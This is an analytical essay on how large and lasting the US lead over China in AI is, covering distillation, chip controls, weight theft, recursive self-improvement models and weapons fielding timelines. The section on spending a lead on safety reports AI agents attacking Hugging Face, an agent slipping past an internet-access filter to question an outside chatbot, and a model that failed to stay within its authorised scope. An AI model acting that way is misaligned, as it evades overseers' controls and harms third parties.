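The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model trailed by a record low of 3 percent in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a benchmark called LiveBench. A percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of a lead in time, because the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain. Public benchmarks also seem to understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares them with private benchmarks and finds that they understate it by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private testers may use outside hosting companies that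 run the Chinese models badly, which would exaggerate the difference.

All these tests also exclude unreleased models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to withhold their best models. Release dates measure the true lead only if both sides wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it. If American companies wait two months longer, the true lead is two months longer than the measured one.

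China has an advantage on price. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 at advertised rates with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese model is weaker, but a user with a fixed budget could make about 70 times as many attempts with it.

### How a lead shrinks

Chinese laboratories can benefit from American progress without stealing anything. Besides copying the proven methods that ChinaTalk mentions, they use American models as tools in their own AI research, according to Anthropic. This will matter more as the models improve, because a company that sells access to an automated researcher may be selling it to its rivals too. To keep the benefit to itself, the company would have to screen its customers very well or give up revenue by keeping its best model off the market.

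Distillation goes further than borrowing methods or tools. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it blamed Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others. The FBI and two other American security agencies made a similar accusation that month but did not cite that figure. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

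The best evidence that distillation matters is the reported effect of blocking it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times in late November, quotes unnamed sources who say that better safeguards at American companies have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai missed its plan to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, partly because of the safeguards. Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. A laboratory's defences therefore do little to protect the American lead unless its American competitors have them too.

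Chinese companies also obtain chips that American export law is meant to deny them. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Quartz (2026) describes another suspected route, in which Chinese companies buy advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the licences required since 2023.

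Renting chips was easier than smuggling them. Until November 2026, American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could legally use American chips as long as they stayed abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

Theft of a model's weights could shrink the lead much faster than any of this. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them has the model. A thief could use the original as soon as it had enough suitable chips running, whereas distillation takes a follower months and yields an imitation.

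Suppose an American laboratory has just finished an AI that can do the work of its research staff, and China is eight months from building one. If China stole the model that week, L for that ability would fall from eight months to the time China needed to set the model up, perhaps a few weeks. The lead would be lost just when Aschenbrenner's argument most depends on it, and the laboratory might not notice the theft. But with a tenth of America's computing power, China could run perhaps a tenth as many copies of the model, and it would have to steal the next version too or build its own.

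Public evidence gives little reassurance that laboratories could stop a state from stealing their model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, described five levels of security, of which only the highest would be likely to defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic's safety policy from the same year did not require its third-level security standard to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Security may have improved since then, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy. But an estimate of the American lead that ignores theft assumes protection that one leading company did not claim to be aiming for in 2024.

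### Could controls stretch it to a year or two?

The main reason to expect a longer lead is America's advantage in computing. Anthropic cites a study that estimates America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Nvidia's Rubin chip is also much faster than Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Rubin can do 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second and move data in and out of memory about five times as fast.

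So far, though, an advantage of that size has given America only a short lead. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 11 times as much computing power to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Chinese model arrived less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Epoch calls its training figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the ratio could be quite wrong. Anthropic would presumably answer that distillation helped Moonshot close the gap, and that better controls would leave Chinese companies with less computing power than they had then. That answer is reasonable, and events since November have started to test it.

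On 19 November the US Commerce Department began to require licences for renting advanced chips in foreign data centres to Chinese companies, above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which uses "SI" to mean AI, reports that operators with existing contracts have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

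Moonshot looks especially exposed, because it rents most of its computing power abroad. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, and at that pace its next flagship, Kimi K4, would come out in January 2027. One of Reuters' sources expects the release around mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its foreign chips entirely, and says Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall.

That would be a delay of about six months. If American companies keep up their pace, adding it to a lag of four to eight months gives a lead of 10 to 14 months. The bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months therefore looks attainable. The top looks doubtful, since it is well beyond the largest gap Epoch has recorded since 2023, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure.

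Even the lower figure rests on one anonymous person's estimate about one company. The national gap depends on whichever Chinese developer is furthest ahead, and some are less exposed than Moonshot. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that several developers train on both Nvidia and Chinese chips, and that DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, Moonshot's troubles may not hold China back by much.

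A lead that depends on export controls also lasts only as long as the controls do. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to China. Ten months later the same bureau was restricting the rental of H100s in third countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also quotes, expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks China's shift to domestic chips could make it harder to restrict through export controls later. The American lead might therefore peak in 2027 and then shrink, which would be a bad outcome if automated research arrives in 2029.

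The latest scores point to a wider gap. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That 18-point gap is twice the gap in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, partly in ways that hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months but doesn't show a calculation.

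### Spending a lead on safety

OpenAI slowed down slightly for safety reasons after a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This training by trial and reward prepares the models for release. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

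OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent slipped past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India, the company stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

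If everyone else kept working, a two-week pause would use up 6 to 12 percent of a lead of four to eight months. But a pause first sets OpenAI back against other American companies. Its pauses would have shortened the national lead only if OpenAI was in front and no other American company could take its place. By late November an Anthropic model led the Artificial Analysis index, and Google and Meta were also ahead of every Chinese developer. A slowdown would shrink America's lead over China only if all the leading American companies slowed down together.

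Shelving a finished model sets a company back less than pausing training, and may protect its lead. Chinese companies cannot distil a model they cannot access, while OpenAI can go on studying it. Outside testers would see the gap narrow even though the American model still existed. OpenAI would still lose some of the model's value, because it cannot safely delegate its own research to an AI that oversteps its instructions. An armed force would face the same problem with higher stakes if it used such a model.

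## How much would automated AI research widen a lead?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop that begins once AI systems do most AI research. A better model then amounts to a larger and more capable research staff, which builds a still better model. The paper adds that older technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips power the tools that engineers use to design chips. That loop never led to runaway progress, because chipmakers had to put in ever more research effort to maintain a steady pace. Whether AI will be different depends largely on the return to research.

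### The return to research

Most of the debate uses a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. Let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

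growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. The return to research is r = λ/β.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, R rises in proportion to A, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers once the software is twice as efficient. The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so with no new hardware, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

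Suppose that nobody duplicates work (λ = 1) and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the next two take roughly four months and three months. If r is one half, the next two take one year and two years. A leader six months ahead therefore pulls away from a follower if r is 2, but if r is one half, the leader slows down and the follower's software gradually catches up.

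Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that automated research might well accelerate without more hardware. In a later Forethought report, Davidson and Tom Houlden let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6. They calculated the probability of a fast explosion by running their model many times over ranges like that, so their results summarise their own uncertainty and are not direct measurements.

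Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Even the figure for software efficiency is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2.

### Does computing power set a ceiling?

In the model so far, thinking is the only input to research. But experiments also need chips, and if the supply of chips is fixed, most of the researchers in a laboratory with a million brilliant automated researchers may be waiting for results.

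Economists describe such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, clever planning can make up for almost any shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and more thinking eventually stops helping. Giving the two equal weight, and writing K for computing power and N for the amount of thinking, both set to 1 today, the speed of research is

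speed = (½K^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When N grows without limit and K stays at 1, the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

Epoch AI used this ceiling as an objection to a software-only explosion. It cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a value like that would end the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling in reply. Forethought reports that economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87. The last column below multiplies the ceiling by a six-month lead.

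| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Ceiling on research speed | Software gap from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 year |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 years |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 16 years |
| 0.87 | about 100 times | about 50 years |
| 1 or more | None | No fixed limit |

Small differences in σ therefore determine whether a lead of months is trivial or enormous. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up from a million times as many researchers implies a σ of about 0.77 in this formula. That value represents a fairly strong bottleneck and is well within the economists' range.

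Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards it, as they would if computing and researchers were good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

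They then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

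The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and they are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. σ would not change if the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

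Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, set σ to 1, an intermediate value. There is no ceiling in this case, but computing still accounts for about two thirds of research effort, and automation multiplies only the remaining third. That cuts the effective return to research by a factor of about three, to below 1. To settle the matter, they propose that AI companies give research teams randomised computing budgets and compare the results.

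Forethought replies, among other things, that economists estimated σ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The economists' data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that research would advance six times faster if everyone on a staff were as good as its best member than if everyone were as good as its typical one. Forethought also argues that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments need not stay fixed.

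Its best reply is that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against the version of the bottleneck argument in which extra thinking is useless.

But a fixed supply of chips could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Gundlach and others, who find that software has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas may help only at large scale, in which case better algorithms would stop helping once computing stopped growing. Or companies may have found ideas that suit large models because they were building large models, and an automated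 laboratory short of chips would look for ideas that suit smaller ones.

Forethought concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1, and that within this range the bottleneck makes little difference until late in the explosion. That understates the bottleneck's effect on the size of a lead. A thousandfold increase in thinking makes research about 10 times faster if σ is 0.83 and about 32 times faster if it is 1. A six-month lead would then amount to about 5 years of software progress at the lower value and 16 at the higher.

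Overall, it gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. By Aschenbrenner's figures, that increase equals the decade of algorithmic progress he expects in a year. So a group more sympathetic to his argument than most thinks its central step probably won't happen through software alone.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of a fast loop is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Josephson (2025) writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the scenario's plausibility may depend on whether a series of rapid algorithmic advances could drive the takeoff.

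Kokotajlo and his co-authors use a progress multiplier, which is the research speed-up s applied to AI software alone. They put it at 5 when AI can outperform the best human programmers, 25 when it can outperform the best AI researchers, 250 when it is vastly better than those researchers, and 2,000 when it is superintelligent in every field. The fictional American company passes all four milestones in 2027.

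At a steady 25-fold speedup, a six-month lead would equal more than twelve years of software progress, and at 250-fold, more than a century. But speeds in the scenario change, so the size of the lead depends on the leader's average speedup over the past six months. A leader that reached 250-fold a month ago, after five months at 25-fold, is about 31 years of software progress ahead of a follower six months behind.

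Multipliers of 250 and 2,000 also require a weaker bottleneck than any of the economists estimate, since their estimates put the ceiling at about 100 at most. New chips would raise the ceiling, but the world's AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3-fold a year, too slowly to matter much over a few months. The larger multipliers are therefore possible only if Forethought is right that AI research is unlike the rest of the economy.

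Kokotajlo's team later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which makes the scenario's dates look early. The result provides almost no evidence about the multipliers, because even the fictional company had only modest help from AI in 2025.

### Is the loop already running?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most useful attempt to check the loop against current systems. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. He and his co-authors ask how much more productive AI researchers must become each time a model gains one point on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

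r × (research gain per point) × (index points per unit of software progress) > 1

One unit of software progress here means a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, which is worth about 6.5 points. If r is 1, the threshold is a gain in research productivity of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to meet the threshold.

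The actual gain seems to be smaller. In a survey for the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent a point by the same arithmetic.

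This calculation is sensitive to the rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. That would be below the 9 percent that Anthropic's survey implies, so the loop would already be sustaining itself.

But a tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the index. Together with the usual four- to fivefold yearly growth in training computing, it would add about 25 points a year, while the best score has risen by about 14 a year. A threefold rate would add about 17, which is much closer. The loop is therefore probably still below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been strengthening and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

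AI companies now rely heavily on their own models. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that in April, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people did in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But merged code and computing budgets are inputs to research, and eight times as much code need not lead to eight times as many discoveries.

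Work that only people can do may limit how much automation speeds up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. Greater efficiency gets more AI research out of each chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model treats the tasks as complements, so speeding up the automated ones helps less and less while people still have to do the others. If people still had to do a tenth of the original work at the original speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, however many AI researchers worked on the rest. The model leaves out limits on training and experimental computing, which would slow research further.

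An acceleration could also start and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". In their example, two processes each use half the computing power, but AI can improve only one of them. Perfecting that one would only double overall efficiency. They also think AI may improve quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and slowly elsewhere. A country could then be years ahead in AI software but not in the science that weapons need.

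In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave a median of 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI able to build its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. These forecasts could both be right, because an AI that can build its successor unaided may still do so no faster than people and AI had been doing together.

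### A six-month lead and a one-year burst

Suppose the loop does speed up AI progress to ten times the normal rate for one year, before limits on computing or ideas return it to normal. Two countries follow the same path, six months apart. The table shows each country's progress in years at the normal rate, counted from the point where the burst begins.

| Months since the leader's burst began | Leader | Follower | Gap |
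|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 years |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 years |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 years |
| 18 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 years |

The gap grows tenfold, to five years, in the first six months, while only the leader is accelerating. It stays there for the next six months because both are moving equally fast. The leader then slows down, while the follower continues at full speed for another six months. By the end of that period, a year and a half after the burst began, the follower is six months behind again.

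Dario Amodei wrote in 2025, in a passage Whitfill and Wu quote, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI helps build smarter AI. In this example, the feedback loop produces only a temporary lead. The advantage becomes durable if the leader uses that time to do something irreversible, or if something prevents the follower from going through the same burst of progress.

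A shortage of computing power could be such an obstacle. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can run about a tenth as many automated researchers and experiments. If some of the research effort is duplicated, with λ at one half, a tenth of the effort produces about a third of the speed. The follower's burst then runs at roughly three times the normal rate instead of ten, and takes more than three years to make the same progress. The gap reaches eight and a half years and stays at five years or more for 27 months.

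Theft would narrow the lead. Suppose the follower steals the leader's best model three months into the burst and has it running a month later, and that the model contains all the progress made up to the theft. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would then be only ten months of normal progress behind, and would finish its own burst one month after the leader. If it had a tenth of the chips, it would soon fall further behind.

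| Follower | Largest gap | Time with a gap of five years or more | Gap when its burst ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chips | 5 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| A tenth of the chips | 8.5 years | 27 months | 2.8 years |
| Equal chips, stolen model | 3.5 years, just before the model is running | None | 1 month |
| A tenth of the chips, stolen model | 5.5 years | About 4 months | 1.8 years |

In these examples, the difference in chips matters more than the six-month head start. If the two countries had started their bursts on the same day, a follower moving at a third of the leader's speed would still have been seven years behind after twelve months. This fits Parrack's view that America's real advantage is its computing power, and it gives a country with more chips a reason to protect that advantage even if that means losing some time.

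However, the tenfold difference may overstate China's handicap, because copying and distillation have so far made up for part of it. The examples assume that, apart from the single theft, both stop when the burst begins. They might stop if the leading laboratories no longer sell access to their best models. But a laboratory that improves its methods by a year's worth of progress every five weeks also produces many secrets worth stealing.

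### Could an economic lead compound?

A lead in AI might outlast the window by turning into another kind of lead, such as an economic one. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI becomes self-reinforcing economic dominance and when it brings only temporary gains. It models a leader and a follower that compete in AI capabilities, deployment across the economy and computing infrastructure. It finds three ways the leader could win for good, one of which is an intelligence explosion.

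The three contests may end at different times. The author's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses DeepSeek as an example: an efficient Chinese model can close the gap in capabilities without closing the gap in deployment, let alone in data centres. On this view, a follower could catch up with the leader's models eighteen months later but still be unable to match the economy the leader had built in the meantime.

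Cunningham and colleagues describe how that might happen. Better AI raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. This already happens within individual companies, where revenue from each model helps pay for the next. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though investors still supply most of the money they spend. A country that seemed to be winning could therefore attract capital well before economic statistics showed that it had won.

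The loop is slow compared with a software explosion because it requires making chips and building data centres. Suppose the leader's success raises the growth of its computing power from 3.3-fold to 5-fold a year while the follower stays at 3.3. The leader's relative advantage in computing power would grow by only 23 percent in six months, but after three years it would be three and a half times as large. Economic compounding is therefore a much better argument for a lead of several years than for a lead of months, and even then the leader has to be able to build the data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

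The country with the best models also might not gain the most. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from those that also involve improving chip technology or producing more chips. A software explosion takes place inside existing data centres and favours whoever already has the most chips. If growth comes to depend on factories, machine tools and electricity, China's larger manufacturing base would matter more, and a country six months behind in software might expand faster than the leader.

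## How quickly could faster research become fielded weapons?

A country that did ten years of research in one would end the year with a decade's worth of new designs but roughly the same factories, test ranges and soldiers. Fielding a weapon means getting it to trained units in useful numbers, and much of that work doesn't happen at a computer.

The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives peacetime figures for how long the Pentagon's costliest weapons take to develop. Major programmes now expect to take just over 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability. The 43 programmes that had reached that point took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not reached it expected to take nearly twelve and a half. The average leaves out six programmes that had yet to set a new date,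 most of them because of long delays. A first capability usually means only that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it.

These figures reflect how the Pentagon buys submarines and missiles, which is slower than it has to be. GAO blames much of the delay on fixing a weapon's requirements years in advance and then developing it one step at a time. Immature technology also causes some of the delay, and automated researchers could help with that. Of 40 programmes that entered a faster route, meant to last five years, 18 had immature technologies when they entered.

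### What thinking can shorten

Design should gain the most. AI systems could search through shapes, materials and circuits, and write control software, much faster than engineers do, though how much faster is still mostly a guess. Pruet and colleagues write that superconductors working at higher temperatures would make it more practical to find submarines by the magnetism of their hulls. They say AI shows promise in discovering such materials, but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. They call for large studies of how much AI speeds up science and technology.

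Testing is harder to speed up. Engineers can do a lot of it in simulation, but a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it is built on, and American law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the example of the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. It first flew about a year after the Navy ordered it in 2012, but the Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019. The THAAD missile defence system was first fielded 13 years after its first tests. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the early failures, so better engineering might have saved some of that time. AI could shorten testing indirectly by reducing errors before the tests begin.

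Autonomous weapons also need data. Steckler notes that the driverless-car company Waymo has a dataset covering more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Armed forces have no comparable dataset for the places where they might fight, and they can't collect one through reasoning alone.

Production can't start until the buildings, machine tools and parts are ready. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. They estimate that converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. These estimates are for projects run by people. AI managers might be faster, but pouring the concrete and installing the machines would still take time.

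Parts are a particular problem for American drones, which depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer says drones cost "literally 100 times more" to build in America, where rules limit Chinese components in weapons. Austin Gray, whose company builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders compete for engines with AI data centres, which use the same models in their generators. Demand for AI data centres is therefore already making unmanned ships harder to build.

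Finally, people have to learn to use the weapon. America agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and some of Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently. It took this long even though the jets already existed and Ukraine was fighting for its survival. AI might make future weapons easier to operate, but good design matters as much as good teaching. The US Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that GAO found did not meet soldiers' needs and that are now going into storage.

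Armies also need new ways of fighting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Germany's Blitzkrieg as a new way of using motor vehicles and radios (CSET 2021). AI could search for the next such idea by running millions of war games, but officers would still have to believe in the idea and practise it.

### A ten-year programme

Suppose a weapon takes ten years to field, with four years spent on design and six on testing, production and training. If AI makes design ten times faster, that stage takes 0.4 years, but the whole programme still takes 6.4 years. If the other stages also take half as long, the total falls to 3.4 years.

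| Change | Design | Testing, production and training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Design ten times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Other stages also twice as fast | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Other stages four times as fast | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Everything ten times faster | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Designing weapons ten times faster would make the whole programme only about 1.6 times faster. Even if design took no time, the remaining work would take six years. To finish within six months, the leader would have to complete testing, production and training in about five weeks, after five months of design.

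These times are much longer than a wide lead lasts. In the earlier example of a one-year burst, the leader was five years ahead of a follower with equal chips for only six months, and the gap was back to six months a year and a half after the burst began. If weapons research sped up in step with AI, a leader who started the 3.4-year programme on the first day of its burst would field the weapon after about 41 months. By then the two countries' laboratories would have been nearly level for almost two years.

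However, a delay that both sides share postpones the leader's advantage without shortening it. The follower has to test, build and train too. If its programme also takes 3.4 years and starts six months late, its weapon arrives six months after the leader's.

At first, only a few units have the new weapon, which limits what the leader can do with those six months. If its factories need two years to re-equip the whole force at a steady rate, only a quarter of the force will have the weapon when the follower's first units get theirs. The follower may also need less than 3.4 years, because copying is usually quicker than inventing and it has had time to steal plans, watch tests and prepare countermeasures.

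If the follower has only a tenth of the leader's chips, it completes the decade of progress 34 months after the leader, and a weapon that depends on all of that progress would also arrive 34 months later. That is long enough to re-equip the force in this example. Slow procurement therefore weakens the claim that a lead of months would be decisive much more than it weakens the same claim about a lead of several years.

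The leader also has to decide when to stop designing. If research kept running at ten times the old pace, three years of testing, production and training would correspond to 30 years of research at the old rate, and the designers would consider the weapon badly outdated by the time it was fielded. But waiting for a better design would use up the lead. The Pentagon already has a mild version of this problem. In 2025 the Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, a light tank that had spent more than seven years in development, as part of a drive to stop buying obsolete and ineffective systems.

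### How fast can a country go when it has to?

Peacetime averages are a poor guide to how quickly a government can develop weapons when it feels threatened. The Manhattan Project took about three years, from the summer of 1942 to the summer of 1945, to build the first atomic bomb. It succeeded partly because the government was willing to spend most of the money on huge plants for enriching uranium and producing plutonium before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

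The Second World War also shows how quickly factories can expand. Denain and Rivière find that American production of fighter planes, which had been growing 1.25-fold a year, grew 2.8-fold a year during the war. Even at that rate, output rises by only about two thirds in six months. America's synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with massive government funding.

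Ukraine provides the best evidence that the later stages can become much shorter. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. It now takes as little as two weeks, mainly because it changed its rules. It produces hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and one Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 each. A 2025 study that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

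Ukraine can move this fast because its drones are cheap and failures do little harm. A soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, his side just stops using it. Nobody could treat a nuclear submarine that way. The drones also still need pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025, and soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

America has managed something similar at least once. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed drone to make an attack drone called LUCAS. It won a $30 million contract for LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. That is impressively fast for American procurement, but it also suggests that a new weapon can be hard to keep from rivals.

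The worked example's assumption that the later stages take half as long is therefore too pessimistic for a cheap drone in wartime. A superintelligent designer would presumably know this and choose weapons that existing factories could make and existing soldiers could use, which is probably the best reply to the argument from procurement data. But weapons chosen because they are cheap and easy to build will also be easy for a rival to build, especially one with China's factories. The leader would need a weapon that its industry could produce in months and that a rival could not copy or counter in the same time. It might find one, but Ukraine's experience is not evidence that it would, since Russia also makes millions of unmanned systems a year.

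### Are software updates different?

A weapon already in service can improve without a new factory. Anthropic's "weeks, not years" claim is based on this, but it is more convincing for some of its three examples (targeting, finding vulnerabilities and drone swarms) than for others.

The best evidence for quick fielding comes from targeting. The American military uses a system called Maven to find and process targets. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. A better model can evidently make a large difference to a system that already has users and data.

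But Maven had been in development since 2017, so the fivefold gain built on years of slower work. It also falls short of autonomous targeting, because people still choose the targets with its help. America used Maven most in the conflict with Iran, where American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler judges that this speed and scale did not lead to strategic success.

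A model on board a drone is harder to upgrade. The best object-detection models that run on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, because a small drone can't carry much computing power or a large battery. Drones could instead use a model in a data centre, but an enemy would try to cut the connection. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI gives it access to the models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. In January 2026, the head of the drone company The Fourth Law said that claims about the state of swarm technology were "overstated". A better model could improve swarms, but armed forces would first need enough suitable drones to put it on.

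"Weeks" seems most plausible for finding vulnerabilities, because the model can do the work in a data centre and needs no new hardware.

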